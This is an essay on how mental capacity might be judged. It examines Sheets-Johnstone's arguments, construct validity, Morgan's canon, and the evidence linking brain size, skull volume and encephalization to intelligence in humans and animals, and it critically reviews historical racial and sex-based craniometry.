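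Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that someone believes measures proneness to anxiety. Scores on it correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair his thinking, and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. None of these things is anxiety itself, and any of them could mislead. If the test really measured academic ambition, as a sceptic might suggest, scores should vary with vocational aims and social class, but in the example they hardly do. The case for the test rests on the whole pattern of results, including the weak correlations where the theory of anxiety leads one to expect none. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observable facts a nomological network.

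Researchers can eventually use a validated test to correct the judgements it was first based on. Psychologists at first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to match their teachers' opinions. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl write, if three teachers complained that a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid, a psychologist would try to find out what had distorted their judgement. Biologists could treat "knowing" in a similar way. They could start from rough opinions about crows and beetles, see which tests of memory and problem-solving give results that agree, and then use those tests to correct the opinions.

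Sheets-Johnstone has a better reply to this than to the case of temperature. Cronbach and Meehl admit that their method works only among people who accept roughly the same network. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it doesn't. People who disagree about whether a bacterium's steering is a kind of knowing have the same problem. Schimmack also complains, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's recommendations, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. A standard of knowing could therefore be testable against evidence in principle and still, at present, depend a good deal on the habits of the people who use it.

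### What neural facts specify "in themselves"

Sheets-Johnstone is right that neuron counts do not *in themselves* specify a standard, but neither does any other fact. The height of a column of mercury became a measure of temperature only through theory and a great deal of checking. Her premise leaves open whether a neuron count could likewise become a standard of mental capacity, given a good theory of what neurons do. To rule that out, she would have to show that no such theory is possible, and she doesn't attempt to.

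She can reasonably answer that the burden of proof is on those who want to use the count. Nobody has a theory that derives the ability to know something from a number of neurons. Cronbach and Meehl complained of test designers who offered "a finespun network of rationalizations" in place of validation, and their complaint also applies to someone who cites a neuron count as proof that an animal "knows" things only in scare quotes. This is a good objection to treating neuron counts as a standard today, but it doesn't rule out using them as a proxy.

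Sheets-Johnstone herself uses an anatomical count as a proxy. To show how much a hunting spider depends on sensing its own movements, she cites the more than 3,000 slit-shaped organs on its walking legs, which respond when the leg's surface deforms. She reasons that with so many organs, the spider may well receive considerable information as it walks. This inference is reasonable, but one would still have to test the spider to find out how sensitive it is.

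### Why a blurred line can still be useful

Writers can still draw a line between knowing and "knowing", even if every such line is somewhat arbitrary. Many countries treat people as adults from the age of 18. Nothing about human development makes 18 correct and 17 wrong, but it would still be a mistake to treat a four-year-old as an adult. Cases near a boundary are hard to classify, but a bacterium and a person may be very far apart.

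Sheets-Johnstone's reasoning could also lead to the opposite conclusion. If nothing justifies treating the bacterium differently from the person, a writer could be consistent by putting quotation marks around what people "know" too. She prefers to remove the marks from what the bacterium "knows" because she believes that its movements really are cognitive. That belief may be correct, but the arbitrariness of dividing lines does not support it.

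She has a reply to the charge that she abolishes all distinctions. In a footnote, she says that denying them is useful "in a heuristic sense", meaning that it gets people to look at what a creature does before they rank it. She also draws her own distinctions, crediting the bacterium with a "meta-corporeal" consciousness, of things outside itself, and reserving "corporeal consciousness" for creatures that sense their own bodies as they move. Her conclusion then becomes good advice about method, which one can accept without believing that every standard is arbitrary. A biologist who writes that a bacterium turns when the sugar runs low tells the reader more than one who writes that it "knows" something, with or without quotation marks.

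### Responsiveness and the thermostat

Sheets-Johnstone's own account begins with responsiveness. She quotes a textbook that calls the capacity to respond an almost universal characteristic of life, and gives examples such as seedlings that bend towards the light, mealworms that gather in damp places and cats that pounce on small moving objects. She is most interested in creatures that move themselves. A beetle crossing rough ground has to adjust to each bump, so it needs to sense both the ground and, through proprioception, the changing position of its own body. In many animals the sensors for proprioception are on the outside of the body, like the spider's slits, while lobsters also have internal ones around their joints. She follows biologists who think that the internal sensors evolved from external ones, and she regards this evolution as the natural history of consciousness.

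Responsiveness could serve as a standard, so that anything that responds in the right way counts as a knower. But Sheets-Johnstone has argued that all criteria are arbitrary because they are human judgements. That would make her own criterion of responsiveness arbitrary too, and if it isn't, other people's criteria may not be either. She would say that she is describing living things as she finds them, not setting a criterion. Yet she chooses which of their features to start from, and someone else might start from memory or inference.

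Responsiveness alone is also too broad a standard. A thermostat responds to a cold room by switching on the heating. The philosopher David Chalmers, quoted in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*, suggested in 1996 that a thermostat might be conscious, and found it hard to see why its not being alive "should make a principled difference". Sheets-Johnstone criticises Churchland for defining life so loosely that a candle flame might just meet the definition, but the thermostat poses a similar problem for her own view.

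She would probably reply that a thermostat does not move itself or sense its own movement. That excludes the thermostat but not some robots, which have motors and sensors that register the angles of their joints. It might also exclude the bacterium, since she attributes to it only the awareness of things outside itself.

*Could All Life Be Sentient?* (Thompson 2022) gives a better way to separate the bacterium from the thermostat. In the theory Thompson presents, a living system must continually produce its own parts and the boundary that holds them together, and it must regulate itself to stay within the conditions in which it can survive. A bacterium swimming away from a toxin does both. A thermostat doesn't build itself, and it will not fall apart if it fails to heat the room. To use this reply, however, Sheets-Johnstone would have to relax her insistence on studying consciousness directly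 and not by way of self-replication, organisation or anything else in definitions of life.

It also would not be enough for her to establish consciousness in the sense of experience. Thompson finds it plausible that all living things can feel, but he also sees a gap between responding to what is good or bad for oneself and feeling it as pleasant or unpleasant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness*, nobody disputes that animals are conscious in the sense of perceiving and responding to their surroundings, but there is controversy over whether there is something it is like to be them.

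### The standard behind Darwin's sentence

Sheets-Johnstone says that neural facts specify no standard, then immediately quotes Darwin's sentence about the extraordinary mental activity of ants, as though it confirmed her point. But ants are a counterexample only to using absolute brain mass as the standard, and some other neural quantity might still do better.

Darwin also needed a standard to call the mental activity of ants "extraordinary." He had in mind what ants do, including their instincts and affections, which he thought remarkable compared with what other animals do. If he had believed that every criterion of mental activity was arbitrary, he would have had no grounds for using the word, and so no reason to marvel at the size of the ant's brain.

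Most people who measure minds by brain mass would agree that ants do impressive things, and Sheets-Johnstone can point out that these two opinions conflict without endorsing either. But the conflict gives them a reason to abandon brain mass only if they trust their judgement of behaviour more. The argument therefore depends on preferring one standard to another, so it cannot show that all standards are equally arbitrary.

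Another passage from Darwin supports Sheets-Johnstone (2011) better, and she used it as an epigraph to a later chapter. In his 1881 book on earthworms, Darwin concedes that readers will find intelligence in a worm very improbable. He doubts whether anyone knows enough about the nervous systems of lower animals to justify this distrust, and reminds readers how much inherited knowledge fits into the "minute brain of a worker ant". Here he does say that the size of the ganglia should not override the animal's observed behaviour. But he again relies on a behavioural standard, since his evidence is how the worms handled leaves and paper.

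### Lloyd Morgan's canon

Conwy Lloyd Morgan, a British founder of comparative psychology, turned this sort of caution into a rule. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, traces the first version to 1892 and the most cited one to 1894. Under Morgan's rule, we may not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by one that stands lower on the psychological scale. If a worm could pull in paper triangles by gripping wherever two edges come close together, we may not credit it with a notion of shape. An investigator can apply the rule to an animal's behaviour without knowing how many neurons the animal has.

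Morgan's canon is a standard for accepting explanations, not a definition of mind. It is also compatible with considerable animal intelligence. In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology*, Morgan wrote that whether animals reason depends on what "reason" means. He had no hesitation in saying that they do if it means profiting from experience and adapting to somewhat varied circumstances. He thought animals could do most of what they do by forming associations from sense-experience, without higher reasoning.

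Morgan's canon became very influential in the twentieth century, but people still argue about what it means and whether it is sound. One difficulty is that its scale of higher and lower faculties puts humans at the top from the start, because Morgan thought psychologists should begin by introspecting on their own minds and then extend their conclusions by comparison. Sheets-Johnstone could fairly call this the bias she objected to.

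The canon is also lopsided, because it guards against crediting an animal with too much but not against crediting it with too little. If an ape and a person behave alike, their common ancestry may make it more likely that they are thinking alike, even when a lower explanation of the ape's behaviour is available. An ingenious critic can nearly always find a lower explanation by adding a separate association for each thing the animal does. Such an explanation uses only lower faculties but may be far more complicated than the one it replaces. Under Morgan's 1892 version, a lower explanation was preferred only if it "fairly" interpreted the activity. The 1894 version dropped that word, although deciding what is fair is often the difficult part of choosing between explanations.

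Morgan later added that the canon does not exclude a higher explanation when there is independent evidence that the animal has the higher faculty. With that addition, the canon comes close to what many of its critics want, which is to follow the evidence and suspend judgement when it is inconclusive. For the worms, this would require a case in which the two explanations predict different results. An experimenter could cut paper into a shape whose edges converge at one end but which slides into the burrow more easily from the other. A worm with only the simple rule would still pull at the converging end.

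## Skull volume and brain size among people

The relation between brain size and ability is easiest to check in people, because they can take an intelligence test and lie still in a scanner. Nineteenth-century anatomists had neither tests nor scanners, and worked only from skulls and their own opinions about the people the skulls had come from.

### Pepper seed and lead shot

Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician, collected nearly a thousand human skulls from around the world. He wanted to know whether the human races were one species or several that God had created separately. For *Crania Americana* (1839), he and an assistant filled each skull with white pepper seed and measured the seed's volume in cubic inches. Seeds vary in size and pack down under pressure, so the readings were erratic. By 1841 Morton had switched to lead shot and was doing all the measuring himself.

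*The Mismeasure of Science* (Lewis, DeGusta and colleagues, 2011) gives Morton's average skull volumes. When he filled the skulls with seed, he got 87 cubic inches for "Caucasians", 83 for "Mongolians" (Asians), 81 for "Malays", 80 for Native Americans and 78 for "Ethiopians" (Africans). His 1849 averages, measured with shot, were 92 for Caucasians, 85 for Malays, 83 for Africans and 79 for Native Americans. The order of Africans and Native Americans had reversed, which is a reason to doubt the averages as a ranking of mental capacity.

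Many people took Morton's skull measurements as a measure of intelligence, and defenders of slavery cited them. Lewis and colleagues doubt that Morton himself equated capacity with intelligence. Mitchell (2018), in *The fault in his seeds*, points out that Morton's written opinions of each race's mental powers follow the order of the skull sizes he measured fairly closely.

Paul Broca, whose Paris skulls Darwin cited, also used shot, and set rules for pouring and packing it so that different people would get the same result. He compared the sexes by weighing brains at autopsy. The brains of 292 men averaged 1,325 grams and those of 140 women 1,144. Broca knew that women's smaller bodies accounted for part of the gap, but he attributed the rest to lesser intelligence, which he took to be already established. The American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould later reanalysed the weights in his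 essay *Women's Brains*. Broca's women were shorter and older than his men, and brains shrink with age. Adjusting for height and age cut the difference from 181 grams to 113.

### Gould's charge against Morton

Gould is better known for arguing, in 1978 and again in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), that Morton had unconsciously skewed his measurements to fit his prejudices. He accepted the shot figures as accurate and based his case on how the averages changed when Morton switched from seed to shot. If seed simply gave low readings, Gould argued, every group's average should have risen by about the same amount, but by his reckoning the African average rose by 5.4 cubic inches and the Caucasian by only 1.8. He imagined Morton filling a large African skull loosely, then pressing seed into a small European one with his thumb.

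Lewis and colleagues remeasured 308 of the 670 skulls whose capacities Morton had published. Morton's figure was clearly wrong for only seven. His three overestimates were all for skulls he had classed as African or Native American, the opposite of what a bias towards Europeans would produce. They also found mistakes in Gould's work, including his claim that Morton never reported the averages, some of them high, for separate Native American peoples. Morton had reported such averages at least a dozen times in *Crania Americana*.

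Newspapers reported the remeasurement as a vindication of Morton, but *Morton, Gould, and Bias* (Weisberg and Paul, 2016) points out that it tested the shot figures, which Gould had never disputed. Accurate shot figures cannot show whether the earlier seed figures were biased. Lewis and colleagues also argued that the seed readings of individual Native American skulls ranged from 12 cubic inches too low to 10 too high, which looks more like carelessness than prejudice. But all those skulls came from one of Morton's races, so they cannot show whether he treated skulls of another race differently.

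Settling the matter required seed readings for individual African and European skulls, but Morton had published only group averages. Mitchell found some of the missing readings, which Morton had written in his own copy of his 1840 catalogue. Mitchell also saw a flaw in Gould's comparison, which was largely between different skulls. Morton had borrowed many of the skulls in his 1839 averages and returned them. By Gould's own reconstruction, Morton had remeasured only 18 of the 29 African skulls and 19 of the 49 Caucasian ones.

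| Morton's group | Rise from seed to shot, Gould's reconstruction (cubic inches) | Rise for skulls measured both ways, Mitchell (cubic inches) |
|---|---|---|
| African | 5.4 | 1.9 (5 skulls) |
| Caucasian | 1.8 | 3.4 (22 skulls) |
| Native American | 2.2 | 2.2 (111 skulls) |

Among skulls with both seed and shot readings, the African readings rose less from seed to shot than the Caucasian ones. This is the only direct evidence at present, and it is against Gould. But five skulls are very few, and most of the African seed readings are still missing, so he could still turn out to be right.

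### From volume to intellect

Even if all of Morton's measurements were perfect, it would not follow that his averages ranked anyone's intelligence. The work of the German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann shows how little such measurements settled. He filled 248 skulls with millet seed, weighed the seed, and published the results in 1836. He concluded that nothing in anatomy justified placing Africans below Europeans in intellect, and he praised Britain for abolishing slavery.

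Tiedemann's data were much like Morton's. He never calculated averages for the races, but Mitchell gives them as 39.6 ounces of seed for Caucasians, the highest, and 37.2 for Africans, the lowest. Tiedemann looked instead at the ranges, which were 28 to 57 ounces for Caucasian skulls and 25 to 54 for African ones. The spread within each group was about twelve times the difference between the two averages. Neither Morton nor Tiedemann explained why he preferred one statistic to the other.

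Tiedemann's choice was better suited to judging individuals, since with that much overlap a skull's volume is almost useless for telling which group it came from. But he too went further than his evidence, because neither he nor Morton had any measure of intellect to compare with the skulls, only travellers' reports and their own convictions. Dujardin's ranking of insects had the same weakness.

Average skull volume can also differ between populations for reasons unrelated to thinking. Morton did not account for stature or for how many of his skulls were women's. Lewis and colleagues, who defend his measurements, say that differences in cranial capacity between populations seem to be largely due to climate. Native Americans historically lived at every latitude from the Arctic southwards, and the average capacities of their different peoples span the full range found among humans. The rank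 of "Native Americans" as a single group therefore depends heavily on which peoples' skulls the collector happened to obtain.

### Brain scans and intelligence tests

With magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), researchers could measure the brains of living people and test the same people's IQ. They usually report the result as a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if the two measures have no straight-line relation and 1 if either predicts the other perfectly. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018) write in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* that the first MRI study, in 1991, reported a correlation of 0.51 in 40 college students, and that estimates shrank as samples grew.

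Small samples explain much of the shrinkage. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, list 0.51 as the correlation for the 20 men in that study and 0.33 for the 20 women. With 20 people, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.09 to 0.78, which barely excludes zero. Small studies that happen to find a large correlation are also easier to publish.

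Pietschnig and colleagues pooled 194 independent samples totaling more than 26,000 people. In healthy people, the correlation between brain volume and IQ was 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.27. Pietschnig's group had also calculated 0.24 in 2015, from about a third as many people. Other teams had calculated correlations from 0.31 to 0.40 from overlapping sets of studies, so Pietschnig and colleagues tested how much the result depended on the analyst's choices. They reran the analysis in 432 defensible ways, such as including only adults, using only the best IQ tests, or correcting for samples whose members were unusually alike. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and were mostly in the 0.20s.

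Among healthy people, the correlation between brain size and intelligence was 0.31 with excellent tests of general intelligence and 0.19 with good ones. Poor tests add noise to the scores, which weakens the correlation, so the true relation is probably somewhat stronger than the average result. Selective publication has the opposite effect and inflates the average. Published results averaged 0.25 and unpublished ones 0.21, and two methods of allowing for missing studies lowered the published figure to about 0.20, which is still well above zero.

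One very large study, *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoids most of these problems. It used data from 13,608 adults in UK Biobank, a British health database. Nave and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, so they could not pick the version with the most striking result. They controlled for sex, age, height and social class, among other things. Brain size correlated with reasoning scores at 0.19 and with educational attainment at 0.12.

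*Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, another analysis of the same database, estimated general ability from four different tests, whereas Nave's team had used a single short reasoning test. The correlation was higher, at 0.276 in 18,426 people, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*. The better measure probably explains much of the gap, and the controls for height and social class may explain some of it too.

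Even a reliable correlation could have an indirect cause. Well-fed children from prosperous homes might grow larger brains and also get better schooling. Lee and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, therefore compared brothers and sisters, who share parents and usually a home. In a sample of 1,022 people, the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.18 after correction for measurement error. In a second sample, of 2,698 people, the correlation with head circumference was 0.19. Earlier sibling studies had found no correlation, but each had fewer than 100 people, too few to detect one this weak. The sibling results largely rule out social class and ancestry as the whole explanation, but not things that differ between siblings, such as a serious illness in infancy.

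Brain volume is therefore related to test scores, and probably has some causal influence on them. But a relation among individuals does not necessarily hold between groups, as Broca's comparison of men and women illustrates. Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 within each sex, and men's brains are larger than women's by somewhat more than one standard deviation. If the relation held between the sexes, men would score about four IQ points higher on average. But *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* describes the average difference in intelligence as very small or absent. Other features of the brain evidently make up for the difference in size.

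### How much a correlation of 0.2 predicts

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in one measure that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.2 therefore accounts for 4% of the variance in IQ and leaves 96% unexplained. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, quotes Nave's team as putting the unexplained share at 98%.

Variance is easy to misread. Pietschnig and colleagues themselves translate 6% of the variance into 0.9 points of a 10-point IQ difference between two people, but 6% of 10 is 0.6. The 0.9 is 6% of 15, the standard deviation of IQ. Even the corrected figure is an average over many pairs, so it doesn't show what caused the gap between any particular two people.

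The correlation *r* is easier to understand as the chance that the larger-brained of two people, picked at random, has the higher IQ. With no correlation, that chance would be 50%. Suppose brain volume and IQ both follow a bell curve. Let *x* be the difference in brain volume between the two people and *y* the difference in their IQs, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Then *y* = *rx* + √(1 − *r*²)*e*, where *e* stands for everything unrelated to brain volume.

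Many such pairs, plotted with *x* across and *e* upwards, form a round cloud that is equally dense in every direction. In the right half of the plot, which spans 180 degrees, the first person in each pair has the larger brain. Within that half, the first person also has the higher IQ above the line *y* = 0, which slopes downwards to the right at an angle whose sine is *r*. For *r* = 0.2 that angle is 11.5 degrees, so the larger-brained person has the higher IQ in 90 + 11.5 = 101.5 of the 180 degrees, or 56% of pairs. In general, the probability that the larger-brained person has the higher IQ is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, with the angle in radians.

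| Correlation | Where the figure comes from | Share of variance | Larger-brained person scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Lowest of the 432 analyses by Pietschnig and colleagues | 1% | 53% |
| 0.19 | Nave and colleagues | 4% | 56% |
| 0.24 | Healthy people, Pietschnig and colleagues | 6% | 58% |
| 0.276 | UK Biobank, four tests combined | 8% | 59% |
| 0.40 | Highest earlier estimate | 16% | 63% |

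At *r* = 0.2, the larger-brained of two randomly chosen people would have the higher IQ 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A person whose brain is two standard deviations above average, larger than about 98% of other people's, has an expected IQ of 106, but about a third of people with brains that large would still score below 100. Brain volume would therefore be a poor way to select people, since a written test is cheaper and far more accurate. The relation is more useful in research, where Nave's team recommend allowing for total volume before looking for links between finer details of the brain and cognitive health.

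These results support Sheets-Johnstone's claim that cranial capacity is not a standard of mental capacity, and show that it is a weak proxy even within one species. Pietschnig and colleagues also infer that neuron number alone is unlikely to explain why people differ in intelligence. That inference is less certain, because their studies measured volume, not neurons. Among the five women in Goriely's figures, the heaviest brain had fewer neurons than the lightest. If volume is a poor guide to neuron number, its weak correlation with IQ leaves open how strongly neuron number correlates with IQ.

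### People with very little visible brain

Skull volume may be the poorest guide to neuron number in people with hydrocephalus. The brain contains chambers called ventricles, filled with a clear fluid that normally drains as fast as the brain makes it. In hydrocephalus the fluid builds up and the ventricles swell, pushing the surrounding tissue outwards against the skull. In a baby, whose skull bones have not yet fused, the head swells too.

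John Lorber, a paediatrician in Sheffield, scanned hundreds of people with hydrocephalus. Roger Lewin described his findings in *Science* in 1980, under the headline *Is Your Brain Really Necessary?* The most famous case was a student at the University of Sheffield with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber said the tissue between the student's ventricles and his skull was only a millimetre or so thick, compared with the normal thickness of about 4.5 centimetres. In the most severe group, fluid filled 95% of the skull. Many of these people were profoundly disabled, but half had IQs above 100.

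If Lorber was right, a person can do university mathematics with perhaps a tenth of the usual brain, but he never published the measurements needed to check the student's case. He told Lewin that he could not say whether the student's brain weighed 50 grams or 150. The scanners of the 1970s were too coarse to reliably measure a layer a millimetre thick. The cortex is normally two to four millimetres thick, so with an error of a few millimetres, the student could have had either most of his cortex or very little of it.

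Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier described a better-documented case in *Brain of a white-collar worker* (*The Lancet*, 2007). A 44-year-old Frenchman went to hospital with weakness in one leg. Doctors had treated his hydrocephalus when he was a baby. Scans showed enormous ventricles surrounded by a thin rim of brain tissue, yet he was married with two children and worked as a civil servant. His IQ was 75, lower than about 95% of people's, with 84 on the verbal part and 70 on the non-verbal part. His case is strong evidence that someone with a drastically misshapen brain can hold a job and bring up a family, but not that such a brain leaves intelligence unaffected.

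Scans also make the loss of tissue look greater than it is. If the inside of the skull were a sphere 14 centimetres across, its volume would be about 1,440 cubic centimetres. A lining of tissue one centimetre thick would look like a narrow rim on a scan, but it would fill 530 cubic centimetres, or 37% of the space. If the fluid had stretched the skull to 16 centimetres in infancy, a lining of the same thickness would fill about 700 cubic centimetres. A lining only a millimetre thick would fill about 60 in the smaller skull, so any estimate of how much brain tissue the student had depends heavily on whether Lorber read the scan correctly.

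A brain can lose volume without losing neurons in proportion. The cell bodies of cortical neurons lie in the brain's thin outer sheet. Beneath it is white matter, made up largely of axons and their fatty insulation. In hydrocephalus, the swelling ventricles press on the white matter first. It can lose water and insulation, and its axons can stretch around the fluid, while many of the cells they belong to survive. After surgeons drain the fluid from a baby's brain, the layer of tissue often thickens again. Dead cortical neurons do not grow back, so at least some of the earlier thinness must have come from squeezing and stretching, although a growing brain also adds new insulation. Severe hydrocephalus also kills neurons, in numbers that vary from patient to patient.

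An ordinary scan distinguishes fluid from tissue but cannot count cells. Counting them requires examining the brain after death, and nobody has reported a count for Lorber's student or the French civil servant. Most of a person's neurons are in the cerebellum, which lies below the ventricles that swell most and so may escape the worst of the pressure. Either man's neuron count could therefore have been much closer to normal than his brain volume was.

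The two cases are therefore evidence against brain volume as a standard, but weak evidence of how few neurons a person can manage with. The effects also depend on how early and how quickly the ventricles swell. Both men had probably had the condition since early childhood, when the brain is still forming its connections and can adapt to slow pressure. An adult whose ventricles swell suddenly can lose consciousness within hours, even when the ventricles are far smaller than these men's were.

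## Brain size relative to the body

A sperm whale's brain weighs about eight kilograms and an elephant's between four and five, yet few people believe either animal is several times more intelligent than a person. The usual explanation is that a large body needs a lot of brain tissue to control it. Darwin allowed for this by comparing the brains of people and apes in proportion to their bodies. Biologists have since tried to calculate how much brain a body of a given size should need.

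### Haller's rule

A bigger animal has more muscle to control and more skin sending signals to its brain. Body size alone accounts for more than 90% of the variation in brain size among primates, according to *Whatever you want* (2019), a study of why research on primate brain evolution gives conflicting results.

Larger animals, however, usually have smaller brains relative to their bodies. An elephant is about 200,000 times as heavy as a mouse, but it breathes using much the same neural circuits and doesn't need 200,000 times as much neural tissue to do so. Biologists usually describe the relation with a power law, E = C × S^r, where E is brain mass, S is body mass, C is a constant for the group of animals and r is an exponent. If r were 1, the brain would be a fixed share of the body. In most groups r is less than 1, so the brain's share, E/S = C/S^(1−r), falls as body mass increases,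 a pattern called Haller's rule. If r is 2/3 and one animal is 1,000 times as heavy as another, the brain's share of body mass is a tenth as large in the heavier animal.

Small animals tend to have larger brains relative to their bodies. The brain makes up between 1/40 and 1/50 of body mass in both people and mice, about 1/560 in elephants, 1/10 in tree shrews, and 1/7 in some very small ants. In the tiniest web-building spiders, the central nervous system fills most of the front part of the body and extends into the legs. Relative to body size, these ants have several times as much brain as people, but hardly anyone takes this as a sign of greater mental capacity.

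Haller's rule also has exceptions. Van der Woude, Groothuis and Smid (2019), in *No gains for bigger brains*, describe genetically identical parasitic wasps, one to two and a half millimetres long, that differ in size because some had more food as larvae. The larger wasps follow the rule, but among the smaller ones the brain stays the same size relative to the body. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so a very small wasp may be unable to support a relatively larger brain.

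### Jerison's encephalization quotient

The American neuroscientist Harry Jerison proposed a measure that allows for body size. The encephalization quotient, or EQ, is an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body. For mammals, with both masses in grams, his formula is

EQ = brain mass / (0.12 × body mass^(2/3)).

An EQ of 1 means that the brain is as large as expected for a typical mammal of that weight. In bodies of the same shape, surface area is proportional to volume raised to the power of 2/3, so that exponent makes sense if much of the brain deals with signals from the body's surface.

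The brain sizes for two of the examples below, the capuchin monkey and the gorilla, are based on skull volumes. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* (Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) lists these as 66.6 cubic centimetres for the capuchin and 490.4 for the gorilla, and each cubic centimetre corresponds to roughly one gram of brain. The body masses are round figures for typical adults, and the gorilla's falls between the typical male and female masses.

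| Animal | Brain mass | Body mass | Expected brain mass | EQ | Brain mass above expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,350 g | 65 kg | 194 g | 7.0 | 1,156 g |
| Capuchin | 67 g | 3 kg | 25 g | 2.7 | 42 g |
| Gorilla | 490 g | 120 kg | 292 g | 1.7 | 198 g |

The encephalization quotient (EQ) ranks humans well ahead of other animals, as most of its users expected, but it also ranks the capuchin far above the gorilla, even though great apes generally do better than monkeys on tests of cognition. *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* cites this pair as a case that EQ fails to explain.

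Part of the trouble is that EQ divides actual brain mass by expected brain mass, whereas the reasoning behind it suggests subtracting. If the expected mass runs the body and the rest is free for thinking, then the amount left over should matter, and the gorilla has nearly five times as much left over as the capuchin. But subtraction also gives awkward results, since an elephant with a 4.6-kilogram brain and a five-tonne body would have about 1,100 grams left over, almost the same as a person.

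The ranking also depends on the exponent, r, and some biologists prefer 3/4 to 2/3. The constant 0.12 cancels out in a comparison of two species. The capuchin's EQ divided by the gorilla's is (66.6/490.4) × (120/3)^r, so only r affects which of them has the higher EQ.

| Exponent r | Capuchin's score divided by gorilla's | Human's score divided by capuchin's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (brain mass alone) | 0.14 | 20 |
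| 0.54 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 2/3 (Jerison) | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 3/4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 (plain ratio) | 5.4 | 0.94 |

The gorilla ranks above the capuchin for any exponent below 0.54. With an exponent of 1, the capuchin ranks narrowly above the human. Biologists choose the exponent by fitting a line to the brain and body masses of many species, so it describes how brain mass scales with body mass. They don't check it against what the animals can do.

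EQ also depends on the reference group. People have an EQ of about 7 compared with other mammals but only about 3 compared with other primates, because primates tend to have large brains for their weight. Jerison's formula fails for very small animals, so comparing an ant's EQ with a person's is meaningless. Below a body weight of about 1.7 milligrams, which is more than many ants weigh, the expected brain is heavier than the whole body.

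EQ also changes when only body size changes. If the person in the table gained 25 kilograms, their EQ would fall from 7.0 to 5.6. Something similar may happen over evolutionary time. *Why big brains?* (2021) cites evidence that brain size in carnivores has lagged behind body size, so a species may have a high EQ because its body shrank recently. Researchers have found no such lag in primates.

### Tests on primates and other animals

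In 2007 Robert Deaner and colleagues tested how well several brain measures predicted the mental abilities of primates. They used estimates of each group's general ability from an earlier analysis, which had pooled the results of many laboratory experiments. Absolute brain size predicted these estimates best, while EQ and other measures that corrected for body size did poorly. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (2022) describes this as the consistent finding of primate studies, although the ratio of the neocortex to the rest of the brain also predicts ability well.

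The result is surprising if large bodies use up brain capacity, because of two species with equally large brains, the one with the smaller body should have more to spare. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* cites papers that dispute Deaner's conclusion, and argues that supporters of absolute size still lack a coherent theory of why it should work. Relatedness between species also complicates the evidence. Apes have larger brains than most monkeys, and monkeys have larger brains than most lemurs, so a correlation across dozens of species may reflect only a few evolutionary changes, any of which could have altered other traits too.

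Evan MacLean and colleagues compared a wider range of animals, 567 individuals from 36 species, in *The Evolution of Self-Control* (2014). In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenters then switched to a transparent tube, and the animal failed a trial if it reached straight for the food and bumped into the wall. In a second task, the animal repeatedly found food under one container, then watched the experimenter move the food to another, and failed if it didn't search in the new place.

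Great apes did best. Across all the species, absolute brain volume best predicted success, and brain size relative to the body had no significant effect. Among primates alone, relative size did predict success, though less well than absolute size.

Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of "self-control"*, objected to calling the ability self-control. The term usually means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later, and neither task offered that choice. The tasks tested something closer to motor self-regulation, the ability to hold back an unhelpful movement. Kabadayi and colleagues add that each animal had only one trial at the container task, which is very little evidence. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reanalysed the data from that task and found that only monkeys and apes scored significantly above chance. The data included very few species of birds and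 rodents, though, so their lack of a significant result is weak evidence that they were guessing.

### Crows and cats at the same task

Only seven of the 36 species were birds, and none belonged to *Corvus*, the genus of crows and ravens. Kabadayi and colleagues therefore gave the cylinder task to five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws.

| Species | Skull volume (cubic centimetres) | Success on cylinder task |
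|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 368.4 | 100% |
| Raven | 14.5 | 100% |
| Jackdaw | 5.2 | 97% |
| Gorilla | 490.4 | 94.4% |
| New Caledonian crow | 7.3 | 92% |
| Rhesus macaque | 89.0 | 80% |
| Grey wolf | 127.1 | 77.3% |

The jackdaws did slightly better than gorillas, whose brains are 94 times as large. Absolute brain size is therefore a poor guide when the comparison includes both birds and apes, perhaps because birds pack their neurons more densely. Among the ten bird species that now had scores, absolute size still predicted success, and did so better than relative size. The task was too easy to separate ravens from chimpanzees, so their perfect scores don't show that they are equally good at holding back.

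Low scores are also hard to interpret. Zebra finches, two kinds of sparrow and a species of parrot improved during their ten trials, which suggests they were learning what a transparent wall is. The crows, ravens and jackdaws had been around transparent surfaces since they were young. Some of MacLean's correlation could therefore reflect the animals' experience with such surfaces, although nobody has shown how much.

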